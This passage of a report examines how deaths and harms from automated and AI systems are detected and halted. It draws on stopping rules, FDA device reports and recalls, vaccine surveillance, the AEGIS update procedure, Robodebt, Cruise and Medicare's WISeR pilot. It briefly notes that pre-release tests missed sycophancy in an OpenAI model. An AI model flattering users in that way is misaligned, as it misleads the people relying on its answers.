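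The first trigger is sensible but slow. A typical unit admits 47 patients a month, of whom eight or nine would be expected to die. That number varies so much by chance that a unit would need about 14 deaths in its first month to set off the trigger. After six months it would need about 64 deaths, a quarter more than the 51 expected. Once every unit has switched, each of the 36 groups (two units share staff and count as one) would have a 2.5% chance of exceeding its upper limit by luck, so about one group would be above its limit at any time, which is manageable if the response is a review but far too many if it is a suspension.

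The second trigger is flawed because its threshold stays at three points however much data there is. When only three or four units have switched for a month, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With 5,000 patients on each side, chance would almost never produce it, but a true rise of two points, or 100 extra deaths, would set off the trigger only about one time in ten. A threshold that started higher and narrowed as patients accumulated would give fewer false alarms early and miss fewer real rises later, since at 5,000 patients a side a gap of 1.5 points is already two standard errors.

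Larsson and colleagues did not set up a formal data monitoring committee because, they argue, the intervention carries minimal risk and they do not plan to stop early for benefit. They calculate that a three-percentage-point rise in mortality across all 22,428 expected admissions would mean about 670 extra deaths. The trial would cause fewer, since every unit spends part of the 13 months on ordinary care, but the potential harm is still large for a study with minimal oversight. They added the numerical triggers in August 2026, nine months after recruitment opened. The design is worth copying for its fast, nearly complete data and its independent reviewers, but a pilot should have its triggers in place on the first day.

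### Rules based on the probability of harm

Bayesian stopping rules are based on the probability that the system is harmful, which a P value does not measure. The committee starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible different relative risks are before the pilot. It updates the prior with the deaths that occur and stops the pilot when the probability of harm passes a chosen level. In *Monitoring of large randomised clinical trials*, Parmar, Griffiths and colleagues (2001) proposed Bayesian monitoring as an alternative to the P values that most committees relied on.

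In the worked example, 60 people have died after four months, where 40 deaths were expected. A sceptical committee might choose a prior equivalent to 20 earlier deaths where 20 were expected. Adding these gives 80 deaths where 60 were expected, so the estimated relative risk falls from 1.5 to 1.33. The probability that the software raises deaths is then about 99%, and the probability that it raises them by more than a fifth is about 81%.

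A committee can also set its stopping point by weighing the risk of continuing a harmful pilot against the risk of stopping a useful one. Suppose the software either raises deaths by half, causing 60 extra deaths a year, or lowers them by a tenth, saving 12 people a year. Continuing is then worse than stopping when the probability of harm exceeds one in six, or 12 / (60 + 12). This low threshold supports a looser rule for harm. If the software saved more lives when it worked, the committee should accept a higher probability of harm before stopping.

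The main objection is that the answer depends on the prior, which the people running the pilot may choose to suit themselves. Checking the data often also raises the false alarm rate. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations, stopping whenever the probability of a benefit passed 97.5% gave false alarms in about 13.5% of trials. Reducing this to 2.5% required a threshold of 99.8%, which left the rule with less power than the e-process. Some Bayesians would reply that the probability should be right given the evidence, and that controlling the false alarm rate is the wrong goal. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, draft FDA guidance from January 2026 accepts either approach, as well as rules based on weighing costs and benefits. A pilot's designers should at least simulate how often their rule would stop a harmless system and tell the people who approve the rule.

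### Whether the boundary should bind

Statisticians and trial designers disagree about what should happen when results cross a boundary. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety* argues that stopping for harm is a medical judgement, and that a committee must be free to stop before the results reach the boundary, for example after two deaths with the same unusual cause, without having to wait for statistical significance. This is right, and treating a boundary as permission to continue until the results cross it would be dangerous.

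It is harder to decide whether a committee should also be free to continue after the results have crossed the boundary. The innocent doctors in the Shipman studies are a good reason to investigate before acting, and Spiegelhalter and Best recommend treating an alarm as a screening result that leads to a cautious investigation in several stages. Han and Qu's self-adjusting software shows that an automatic response to false alarms can itself do damage. But people who have spent years on a system can usually think of an innocent explanation for extra deaths, so a rule they can set aside whenever they find one offers little protection.

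If designers assume that a trial will always stop when it crosses the boundary for harm, they can relax the threshold for declaring a benefit, because fewer harmful or useless treatments would reach the final analysis. But the committee may ignore the boundary, and if it lets the trial continue, the risk of a false claim of benefit rises above 5%. Designers can avoid this by calculating the threshold for benefit as if the boundary for harm did not exist.

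For most automated systems, the best compromise is a partly automatic response. Crossing the boundary would stop new sites and patients from joining and start a review, while existing patients would keep their service unless the reviewers decided otherwise. This limits the damage from a false alarm and requires those who want to expand to justify it. The review also needs a deadline, because in the worked example the software kills five more people each month the review lasts.

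## Surveillance after the system is in general use

A pilot that never reaches its stopping boundary usually ends with a decision to give the system to everyone. By then, the developers have ruled out only large and common harms. Suppose the renewal software has a fault that kills one user in 50,000 each year. In a pilot with 10,000 people, the chance of at least one such death in a year would be 18%. Among a million users, the fault would kill about 20 people a year, alongside about 10,000 who would have died anyway.

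General use also brings in people whom the pilot left out, such as the emergency patients excluded from the Kenyan trial. People's data can drift, for example when new technology measures more accurately (Rotalinti, 2026). Developers also update the software, and the old version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform. Once everyone has the system, there is no group without it left for comparison.

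### Two ways to count harm

Medical device regulators rely heavily on incident reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send when they suspect a product has failed. They can instead link a list of everyone exposed to the product with hospital and death records.

| Step | Incident reports | Linked records |
|---|---|---|
| Count the people exposed | Nobody does | Analysts take every user, with dates, from the product's own records |
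| Find the people harmed | Someone notices an injury, suspects the product and reports it | Hospital and death records supply every case, whether or not anyone suspected the product |
| Estimate how many cases would have happened anyway | Analysts borrow a rate from elsewhere and guess what share of cases people report | Analysts count the same injury in unexposed people, or in the same people at other times |
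| Raise the alarm | A reviewer notices an odd cluster | The count crosses a threshold set in advance |

Suppose a million people use the renewal software, and 500 of them would normally go to hospital each year with dangerously high potassium. A faulty update doubles that number. By the formula for a known baseline, linked records would reliably reveal the rise after about 11 extra admissions, or eight days, plus the time the records take to arrive. If doctors report only one admission in 20, the reports would take more than five months to reveal it, by which time the fault would have put 220 extra people in hospital.

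Comparing the number of reports over time also assumes a constant reporting rate. If a news story prompts doctors to report one admission in ten instead of one in twenty, the number of reports will double even though the software has not changed. Without a count of users and a known reporting rate, nobody can distinguish such an increase from a real rise in harm.

### The TruDi reports

The US record on a surgical device called TruDi has this problem. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. According to Reuters, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in about the first three years the device was on the market, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events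 since the change.

The reports describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It also said there was "no credible evidence" linking the device or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them.

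The company is right about what the reports can prove. The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the FDA's database does not record how many operations there were. If surgeons used the device about nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. The reports also cannot be used to separate the software's contribution from the surgeon's decisions or the ordinary risks of the operation. But this lack of proof is not evidence of safety, because nobody has published a comparison that could provide such evidence. The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, starting with the number of operations before and after the change.

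The rest of the database is no better. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them, possibly only because their makers were diligent about reporting. Every report omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted its date. Two reports recorded deaths, but according to the text of both, the device was not involved.

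The FDA's reporting categories are malfunction, injury and death, and a slow loss of accuracy fits none of them. If a model starts missing 12% of tumours instead of 10%, no single missed tumour looks like a malfunction. A radiologist who notices one has no reason to report it, and the patient may not learn about it for years.

### What recalls add

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault than a report, because someone has decided that the product needs correcting or removing. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. They counted a recall once for every device it covered, so there may be fewer than 182 separate faults. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 recalls.

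Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the figure for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. Part of this gap may exist because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But after adjusting for the devices' ages, Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year and 8.2% within five years. Recalls therefore seem to cluster early, which is a good reason to monitor most closely just after launch.

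*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found recalls for 5.8% of AI devices and reports of adverse events for 5.2%, both lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. The lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer or that their faults are harder to notice.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that reports miss many faults. The researchers searched for warnings about 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching entry in either source. Either those faults were found in other ways, such as by manufacturers' own checks, or the search by product name missed the reports. Ren and colleagues also found recalls for 12.1% of products that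 combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software, so some of the recalls may have had little to do with AI.

### How vaccine monitoring works

The most developed use of linked records is in vaccine safety. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several large health plans use a method called rapid-cycle analysis. Before a vaccine comes into use, analysts list the illnesses they will watch for and the period after a dose when each would be likely to appear, such as seizures within a week. As new data arrive, usually weekly, they match vaccination records to hospital and clinic visits and count the cases of each illness within its period.

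The analysts then compare the count with an expected number, which can come from earlier years or from people vaccinated a few weeks before, for whom the risky period has passed. The second comparison works even when everyone is vaccinated, and both groups live through the same flu season. Because the analysts look every week, they use a sequential test like those described in the previous section. If the test gives a signal, they check for data errors and read patients' charts before starting a full study.

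Two American vaccine scares show what such a system can add to incident reports, and where reports do better.

### Fifteen cases in 1999, six in 2021

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, received its US licence in August 1998. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in the earlier trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control groups. Chance could easily explain the difference, but officials put the condition on the label and asked doctors to report it.

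By 7 July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine, the national reporting system had received reports of 15 cases of intussusception. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* calculated from New York hospital records that 14 to 16 vaccinated infants would develop the condition by chance in the week after a dose. Only 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within that week, so the raw count was no higher than expected.

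CDC was suspicious for other reasons. It knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and the system had received four reports of the condition after other vaccines in the previous eight years. Most of the 15 cases also occurred within a few days after the first dose.

Linked records at the health plan Kaiser Permanente in Northern California also suggested a higher risk. They covered 16,627 doses but included only three vaccinated infants with the condition. The estimated risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the risk without the vaccine, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota were similar and also inconclusive.

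On 16 July CDC recommended postponing further doses of the rotavirus vaccine. The decision was sound despite weak evidence, because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before then. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes the linked-record study that followed, which covered 463,277 children. Vaccinated infants were 30 times as likely as others to develop intussusception three to seven days after their first dose (interval 8.8 to 104.9). The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants who received it. The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

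The narrow time window made the harm detectable. At the New York rate, the study's 56,253 vaccinated infants would be expected to have only about 0.4 cases in any five days, so a handful of extra cases stood out. Over a full year, they would be expected to have nearly 30, and a handful more could be due to chance.

*Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Marks and Schuchat, 2021) announced on 13 April 2021 that the agencies were reviewing six cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain, after more than 6.8 million doses of the Janssen vaccine. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. According to CDC's *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, the agencies recommended a pause that lasted until 23 April. After two emergency meetings, CDC's advisers supported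 resuming use, with education about the risk.

In both cases, incident reports gave the first warning. With only six cases in 6.8 million doses, a linked database covering a tenth of the doses would probably have contained one case or none. A national reporting system can detect a harm this rare if it is unusual enough for doctors to recognise. A health service also needs linked records, because they are better for measuring the risk and for detecting a rise in a common illness, which no individual doctor would notice.

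### What AI deployments lack

Vaccine monitors know who received which product and on what day, but hospitals often have no such record for AI. A patient's notes may not record that software read the scan, which version it was, or whether the doctor followed its advice. It can even be hard to tell which products use AI. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, describes a 2026 study of 1,546 entries for medical software in the European Union's device database. The researchers found that 386 of the products used AI, but only 28 of those could be identified as AI from the database.

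Vaccines also cause harm at a predictable time. Most known side effects appear within weeks of a dose, so analysts can compare those weeks with later ones. Software that renews a patient's prescription every 90 days affects the patient continuously, so there is no later period without exposure. Its harms may also look like ordinary illness. A stroke in a 75-year-old with high blood pressure draws less attention than a rare clot in a 30-year-old.

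A vaccine stays the same from dose to dose, so results from millions of doses are evidence about one product. An AI tool may change every month, as Waymo's software does, and hospitals may set different alert thresholds, so pooled results can hide a fault in one version or at one site.

Some of these problems can be overcome with AI deployments. A sinus operation is a single, dated event, and a stroke caused by an injured artery would usually follow within days. If hospital records named the navigation system and its version, analysts could count strokes after operations with TruDi's AI, with the older software and with rival devices. The renewal service has a complete list of its users and the date of every prescription, so it mainly lacks a link to hospital and death records. A chatbot that gives health advice to anonymous users would be much harder to monitor.

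### Did England's mortality alerts save lives?

Linked records can reveal a rise in deaths, but it is harder to show that a warning saves lives. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* examined this for English hospitals. Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have run a monthly CUSUM on deaths in each group of diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust. When a CUSUM crosses its boundary, they write to the trust and the national regulator. The letter arrives about three months later, and the regulator typically finishes its inquiries about six months after that.

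From January 2011 to November 2013 the system generated 255 alerts. The researchers sent 203, holding back repeats and those based on very few deaths. They evaluated 172 of those sent, excluding further repeats and trusts that had closed or merged. Over the 35 months around each alert, these groups of patients had 14,452 deaths, compared with 11,083 expected. This 30% excess partly reflects selection, because the 35 months include the high deaths that triggered the alert.

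The next table gives the average for one group of patients at one trust.

| Period | Deaths per month | Expected per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 months before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Last three months, including the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| 1–3 months after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| 4–6 months after | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| 10–12 months after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |
| 22–23 months after | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.06 |

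The paper reports that the risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. The averages fell by about 40%, from 1.89 to 1.14. The 61% is probably relative to a projection in which deaths kept rising by 5% a month, as they had before the alert.

Most of the fall came too early for the letters to have caused it. About 70% of the total fall, from 1.89 to 1.06, happened within three months, when most trusts had not yet heard from the researchers or had only just heard from them.

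Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. Suppose a group of patients has a steady risk of death 20% above the expected level. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths is near 1.2 in most quarters, but in one unlucky quarter it reaches 1.9 and sets off an alert. In the next quarter the ratio will probably be near 1.2 again, even if nobody has done anything. This happens with real problems as well as false alarms, because bad luck also helps push a high-risk group over the alert boundary.

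The researchers estimate that chance alone could account for up to 49 of the 255 alerts, but acknowledge the true number may be higher. Leaving out repeat alerts also makes the fall look steeper, because hospitals with lasting problems are the most likely to trigger a second alert.

Another possible explanation for the early fall is that hospitals noticed the deaths in their own data and acted before the letter came. Visits to some of them supported this. In that case monitoring helped, but the national letters did not cause the early improvement. The slower decline over the next 20 months could reflect the letters and the regulator's inquiries, though some of it might have happened anyway. Changes in how hospitals coded their patients do not seem to explain the fall.

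The evaluation therefore gives little evidence that the alerts saved lives. Alerts can find real trouble, though, and an early one was critical in prompting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. To measure the benefit, the researchers could randomly choose which letters to send at once and which to delay, or compare groups of patients just above and just below the alert boundary. Similarly, a developer who patches software after an unusually bad month will usually see fewer deaths the next month, even if the patch does nothing.

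### How many tools anyone monitors

Nobody knows what share of clinical AI tools are monitored after launch. Dolin and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for FDA-registered tools that have a surveillance plan, but some hospitals may monitor tools that came without a plan, and some manufacturers may not carry out theirs. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive.

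Published evidence is scarce. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four research databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after its development. They found 18, only some of which monitored a tool in live use. Those live studies came mostly from rich countries and disproportionately from radiology. By comparison, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. The search did not cover hospitals' internal reports or manufacturers' documents, so monitoring must be more common than the count of 18 implies, but outsiders cannot check the quality of this unpublished monitoring.

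### Controlling updates

Most AI medical devices do not learn from new patients while in use. Manufacturers lock the model, as Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues explain in *AEGIS* (2026), and must test any change before releasing it. Since its final guidance of August 2025, the FDA has let manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. Once the agency approves this predetermined change control plan, they can release updates that stay within it without a new application. The European Union has no equivalent route.

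*Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) points out that models which are never updated can also endanger patients, so a regulator has to consider both the risk of a new version and the risk of keeping the old one.

AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues published in October 2026, is a procedure for making both judgements each time new data arrive. The developer retrains the model and tests it on a fixed set of cases never used for training. AEGIS then approves the new version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use seems to be failing or if the newest patients look very different from earlier ones.

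The researchers tested AEGIS on old records with a model that detects sepsis. The original version caught 72.3% of cases. A later version caught 70.2%, and AEGIS sent it for review because the drop exceeded the permitted 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers corrupted the training data, the new version caught 42.8% of cases, and AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the old one.

More worryingly, AEGIS approved the version after the one sent for review, although it was slightly worse, catching 69.7% of cases. It did so because the alarm about the current version had gone off, which the procedure treats as a reason to replace that version sooner. But the researchers had triggered the alarm by distorting the records of 100 patients. In a real hospital, a faulty data feed could likewise lead to a weaker model being approved. An alarm should prompt a human review of the replacement,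 and the replacement should still have to pass the same test.

A second trial, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, shows how small losses can add up. One version scored 0.742 out of a perfect 1 for how closely its outlines matched the reference outlines. The next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected them all because they scored lower than the last approved version. Each approved version becomes the standard for the next, so if AEGIS had allowed drops of slightly more than 0.019, it would have approved all five and the score would have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698. Also comparing every version with a fixed standard would limit the total loss.

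AEGIS also needs large batches of patients to detect a change. When the researchers compared patients from two real hospitals, it detected the difference in every batch of 500, but in only 11% of batches of 200 and none of the batches of 100. It gave no false alarms in 100 batches of each size. Like the signals Solozobov tested, it cannot detect concept drift. Afdideh and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and nobody has yet shown that AEGIS protects patients.

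Some developers already test updates in a similar way. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into medical record software. Its engineers use clinicians' feedback to decide what to fix, and they run each new version through the full set of test cases before releasing it. These tests catch old faults that return but can miss new kinds, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy.

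A developer could find some of those faults by giving each update to a randomly chosen half of users first. This would also restore a comparison group without taking the software away from anyone. With a million users and a baseline mortality of 1% a year, one month of data would have an 80% chance of revealing a 20% rise in deaths, and three months of data would have the same chance of revealing a rise of about 12%. A risky update could go to a much smaller group first. The comparison would not reveal a harm that both versions cause, so the service would still need its group of patients on ordinary renewals.

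## Who sees a warning, who can halt the system and how policymakers learn of it

Detecting excess deaths protects people only if someone then stops the system. In most trials and pilots, the people who see the first sign of harm cannot order a halt, so stopping the system depends on them telling someone who can.

### How a data monitoring committee works

In a large clinical trial, the members of the independent data monitoring committee are usually the first to see a rise in deaths. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how these committees should operate. The sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) appoints and pays the members. They should have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. People known for strong views about the treatment are usually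 unsuitable.

CTTI (2025), an American partnership that works to improve clinical trials, considers it essential to include statisticians and clinicians from the relevant field. For trials that rely on routine hospital records, Simon and colleagues also include people who know how those records can be wrong.

A committee meeting has an open and a closed session. The sponsor and investigators can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and late data. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the figures attend the closed session, where they compare deaths and other outcomes between the trial's arms. Labelling the arms A and B does not make the figures safe to share, because anyone who sees a large gap can guess which arm is which. Afterwards the committee advises the sponsor to continue, change, suspend or stop the trial. It usually advises continuing as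 planned.

The sponsor and committee agree on a written charter before the first patient enrols, setting out when the committee meets and what it sees. CTTI recommends letting members call extra meetings, request new analyses and look at unchecked data without telling the sponsor, who might otherwise guess that something was wrong. These powers help only if members ask the right question. The board of the Yale kidney-alert trial, for example, reviewed it four times without separating the results by hospital.

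The committee can only recommend a halt, and the sponsor decides. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, CTTI says the sponsor should send its reasons and the committee's written advice to regulators and ethics boards, which can act on their own authority. This gives the committee some leverage, since a sponsor who ignores a warning has to explain the decision to someone who can overrule it. A government pilot that no regulator oversees may have nobody who can overrule the sponsor.

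### Why sponsors do not see the results, and what that costs

Early results are unreliable. If each arm of a trial expects ten deaths, chance alone will produce a gap of five or more deaths about three times in ten. A sponsor seeing such a gap might change the main outcome or drop a hospital, and doctors who heard of it might steer patients towards the arm that seemed safer. Either reaction would make the final result impossible to trust. The FDA also notes that a sponsor who has not seen the results can change the trial in response to outside news without anyone suspecting manipulation. A minister who has promised savings also has reason to publicise a good quarter and keep quiet about a bad one.

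Because of this secrecy, the person who can halt the system knows the least about it. The FDA advises committees to support a recommendation with only the data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. An official may therefore have to withdraw a popular service based on a short letter, and will be inclined to ask for more evidence. In a rollout to a million people with a baseline mortality of 1% a year, a 10% rise in mortality would kill about 19 more people each week while the official decides.

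The problem is worse when the government is the sponsor. *Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns* describes an American trial of treatment for newborns exposed to opioids. The trial's committee advises the directors of two government research programmes, who alone decide whether to halt it. CTTI recommends that committees for government trials be free to meet without staff from the sponsoring agency.

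Committees sometimes wait too. *Early Stopping in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* (Morain, Carrithers and colleagues, 2021) describes the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy in healthy older women. As evidence of harm grew, the trial's committee waited to stop it until the evidence was very strong, because millions of women outside the trial were already taking hormones and weak evidence would not have changed what their doctors prescribed. That reason was defensible, but it does not apply to a new automated system that officials can switch off for everyone.

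### Why pilots often lack timely data or a committee

FDA rules require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who have not consented. The agency strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness, but accepts that a short trial may finish before a committee could usefully meet. It suggests planned pauses or a single independent monitor for such trials.

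Morain, Carrithers and colleagues report that monitoring committees rarely receive safety data in real time in pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary care and often take their results from routine records. Morain, O’Rourke and colleagues also warn, in *Decisions About Early Termination*, that one arm may report more harm only because staff are in closer contact with its patients. In the SPOT suicide-prevention trial, staff exchanged messages with patients in the outreach groups but never spoke to the control group, so the investigators excluded from the safety comparison any suicide attempts that staff happened to hear about. Renewal software that asks about side effects every 90 days would create the same imbalance.

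Simon and colleagues argue that a single safety officer can answer most questions, and that a board is necessary only when somebody has to compare the trial's groups confidentially. This is sensible for a low-risk trial, but without that comparison nobody can detect a rise in a common illness. In one of their trials, software prompted doctors to treat heart risks in people with serious mental illness. The monitoring plan compared psychiatric admissions and suicide attempts between the groups, but it did not track the side effects of the recommended drugs, because earlier trials had established them. However, those trials show how often a drug harms the patients whom doctors chose for it, and software may lead doctors to prescribe it to different patients.

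*Monitoring in pragmatic trials lessons from the NIH pragmatic trials collaboratory* (2025), which draws on 32 trials, recommends deciding beforehand what evidence would end a trial. Officials who launch a pilot as an administrative reform may see no need to decide this in advance.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that it was wrong or repay part of the benefit.

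Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no wages would appear to the software to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It would treat that person's honest report of no income as false. The software was working as its designers intended, so a test for malfunctions would have found no fault.

The first warning came in 2014, before launch, when the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. But the proposal a cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official in the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the proposal.

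The scheme began as a pilot later in 2015 and then expanded. By the end of 2016 people were complaining that their debts were wrong and possibly unlawful, and in January 2017 the department paused the scheme to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. A second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme resumed and ran until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. This was about five years after the first warning.

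The anti-corruption commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It judged the admissible evidence too weak to prosecute either official, and found that the other four people it investigated had not acted corruptly.

Warnings about deaths reached a minister much sooner. The Royal Commission, a later public inquiry, found that by July 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, as quoted in the National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities*. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases but did not lead to a review of the whole scheme.

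Reviewing a single case can show whether staff followed the procedure, but not whether the procedure itself is harmful. After one such review, Tudge wrote to a dead man's mother that the department had handled her son's case appropriately. The Royal Commission found the letter misleading.

A summary released by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists four institutions that did nothing to hinder the Robodebt scheme, including the Ombudsman and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the software would go on issuing others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a system to bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials and better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

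### What Robodebt's deaths can show

The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was confident that there had been others. The evidence came from individual histories, including two mothers' testimony about their sons. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten quotes the inquiry's more cautious wording about a third person, whose death "appears to have resulted" from a letter sent in 2017. Suicide usually has several causes, but testimony and letters can show that a debt was one of them.

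*No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, a fact-check by the Australian university RMIT, traces the claim to the department's 2018 answer to a senator. The department reported that 2,030 people had died after receiving a letter, but nobody had collected their causes of death.

The figure has no baseline. If 700,000 adults received letters and 0.15% of such adults die each year, about 2,100 would die within two years even if the letters harmed nobody.

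Counting only suicides would be a better test, but the expected number would probably be too small for a moderate rise to be detectable. Recipients may also have been poorer or more often ill than other Australians, which would make the national suicide rate an unsuitable baseline. The department could have sent the letters in random order and compared people who had received one with people who had not yet been sent one. Without such a comparison, the total number of deaths the scheme caused remains unknown, and three is best read as a minimum.

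### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise had clear evidence of the dragging within hours. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company finished meeting officials the next day. Employees played the officials a video instead of telling them about the dragging, expecting them to see it for themselves, but a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped.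 Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

The California department learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete reports, and another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

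In this case, a single recording was enough to show a dangerous fault, and an agency could halt the cars without waiting for a minister. The agency still took 22 days to do so because the regulators relied on the company to show them what had happened, and it did not have the full video for the first half of that time.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a pilot by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it for six years. Companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for wounds, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors can ask for approval first, or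 treat the patient and face a review before payment.

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. CMS adjusts their pay using measures that include how quickly decisions are made and the experience of doctors and patients. The measures it announced do not include survival. For most of these treatments, pain and mobility are more important to measure, because a wrong refusal is more likely to leave someone unable to walk than to kill them. Wound care is an exception, since an untreated wound can become infected.

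Before the launch, doctors' groups and members of Congress warned that the reviews would delay or block necessary care and the payment scheme would reward refusals. CMS answered that a licensed clinician must make every refusal, that doctors can resubmit a request, and that the pilot excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. These safeguards are useful, but they do not measure whether patients fare worse.

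CMS is unusually well placed to find out whether the pilot is harming patients, because it holds Medicare patients' medical claims and dates of death. It could follow everyone whose doctor made a request and compare them with similar patients in other states. It would need the list of requests, since a treatment that never happened produces no claim. The companies will see refusals, appeals and long waits first, but they earn more when Medicare pays for less.

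The law behind such pilots requires CMS to evaluate patients' outcomes and publish the results. CMS must also change or end a pilot unless it expects the pilot to reduce spending without lowering quality, or to improve quality without raising spending. The law sets no deadline for that judgement.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. A developer who wants to test such a system on real people outside a regulatory sandbox needs a plan approved by a national authority. A test may last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test. Once the system is on sale, its provider must monitor it throughout its life.

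These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In practice, this also delays monitoring and incident reporting. The act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because software that only applies rules written by people does not count as AI under it.

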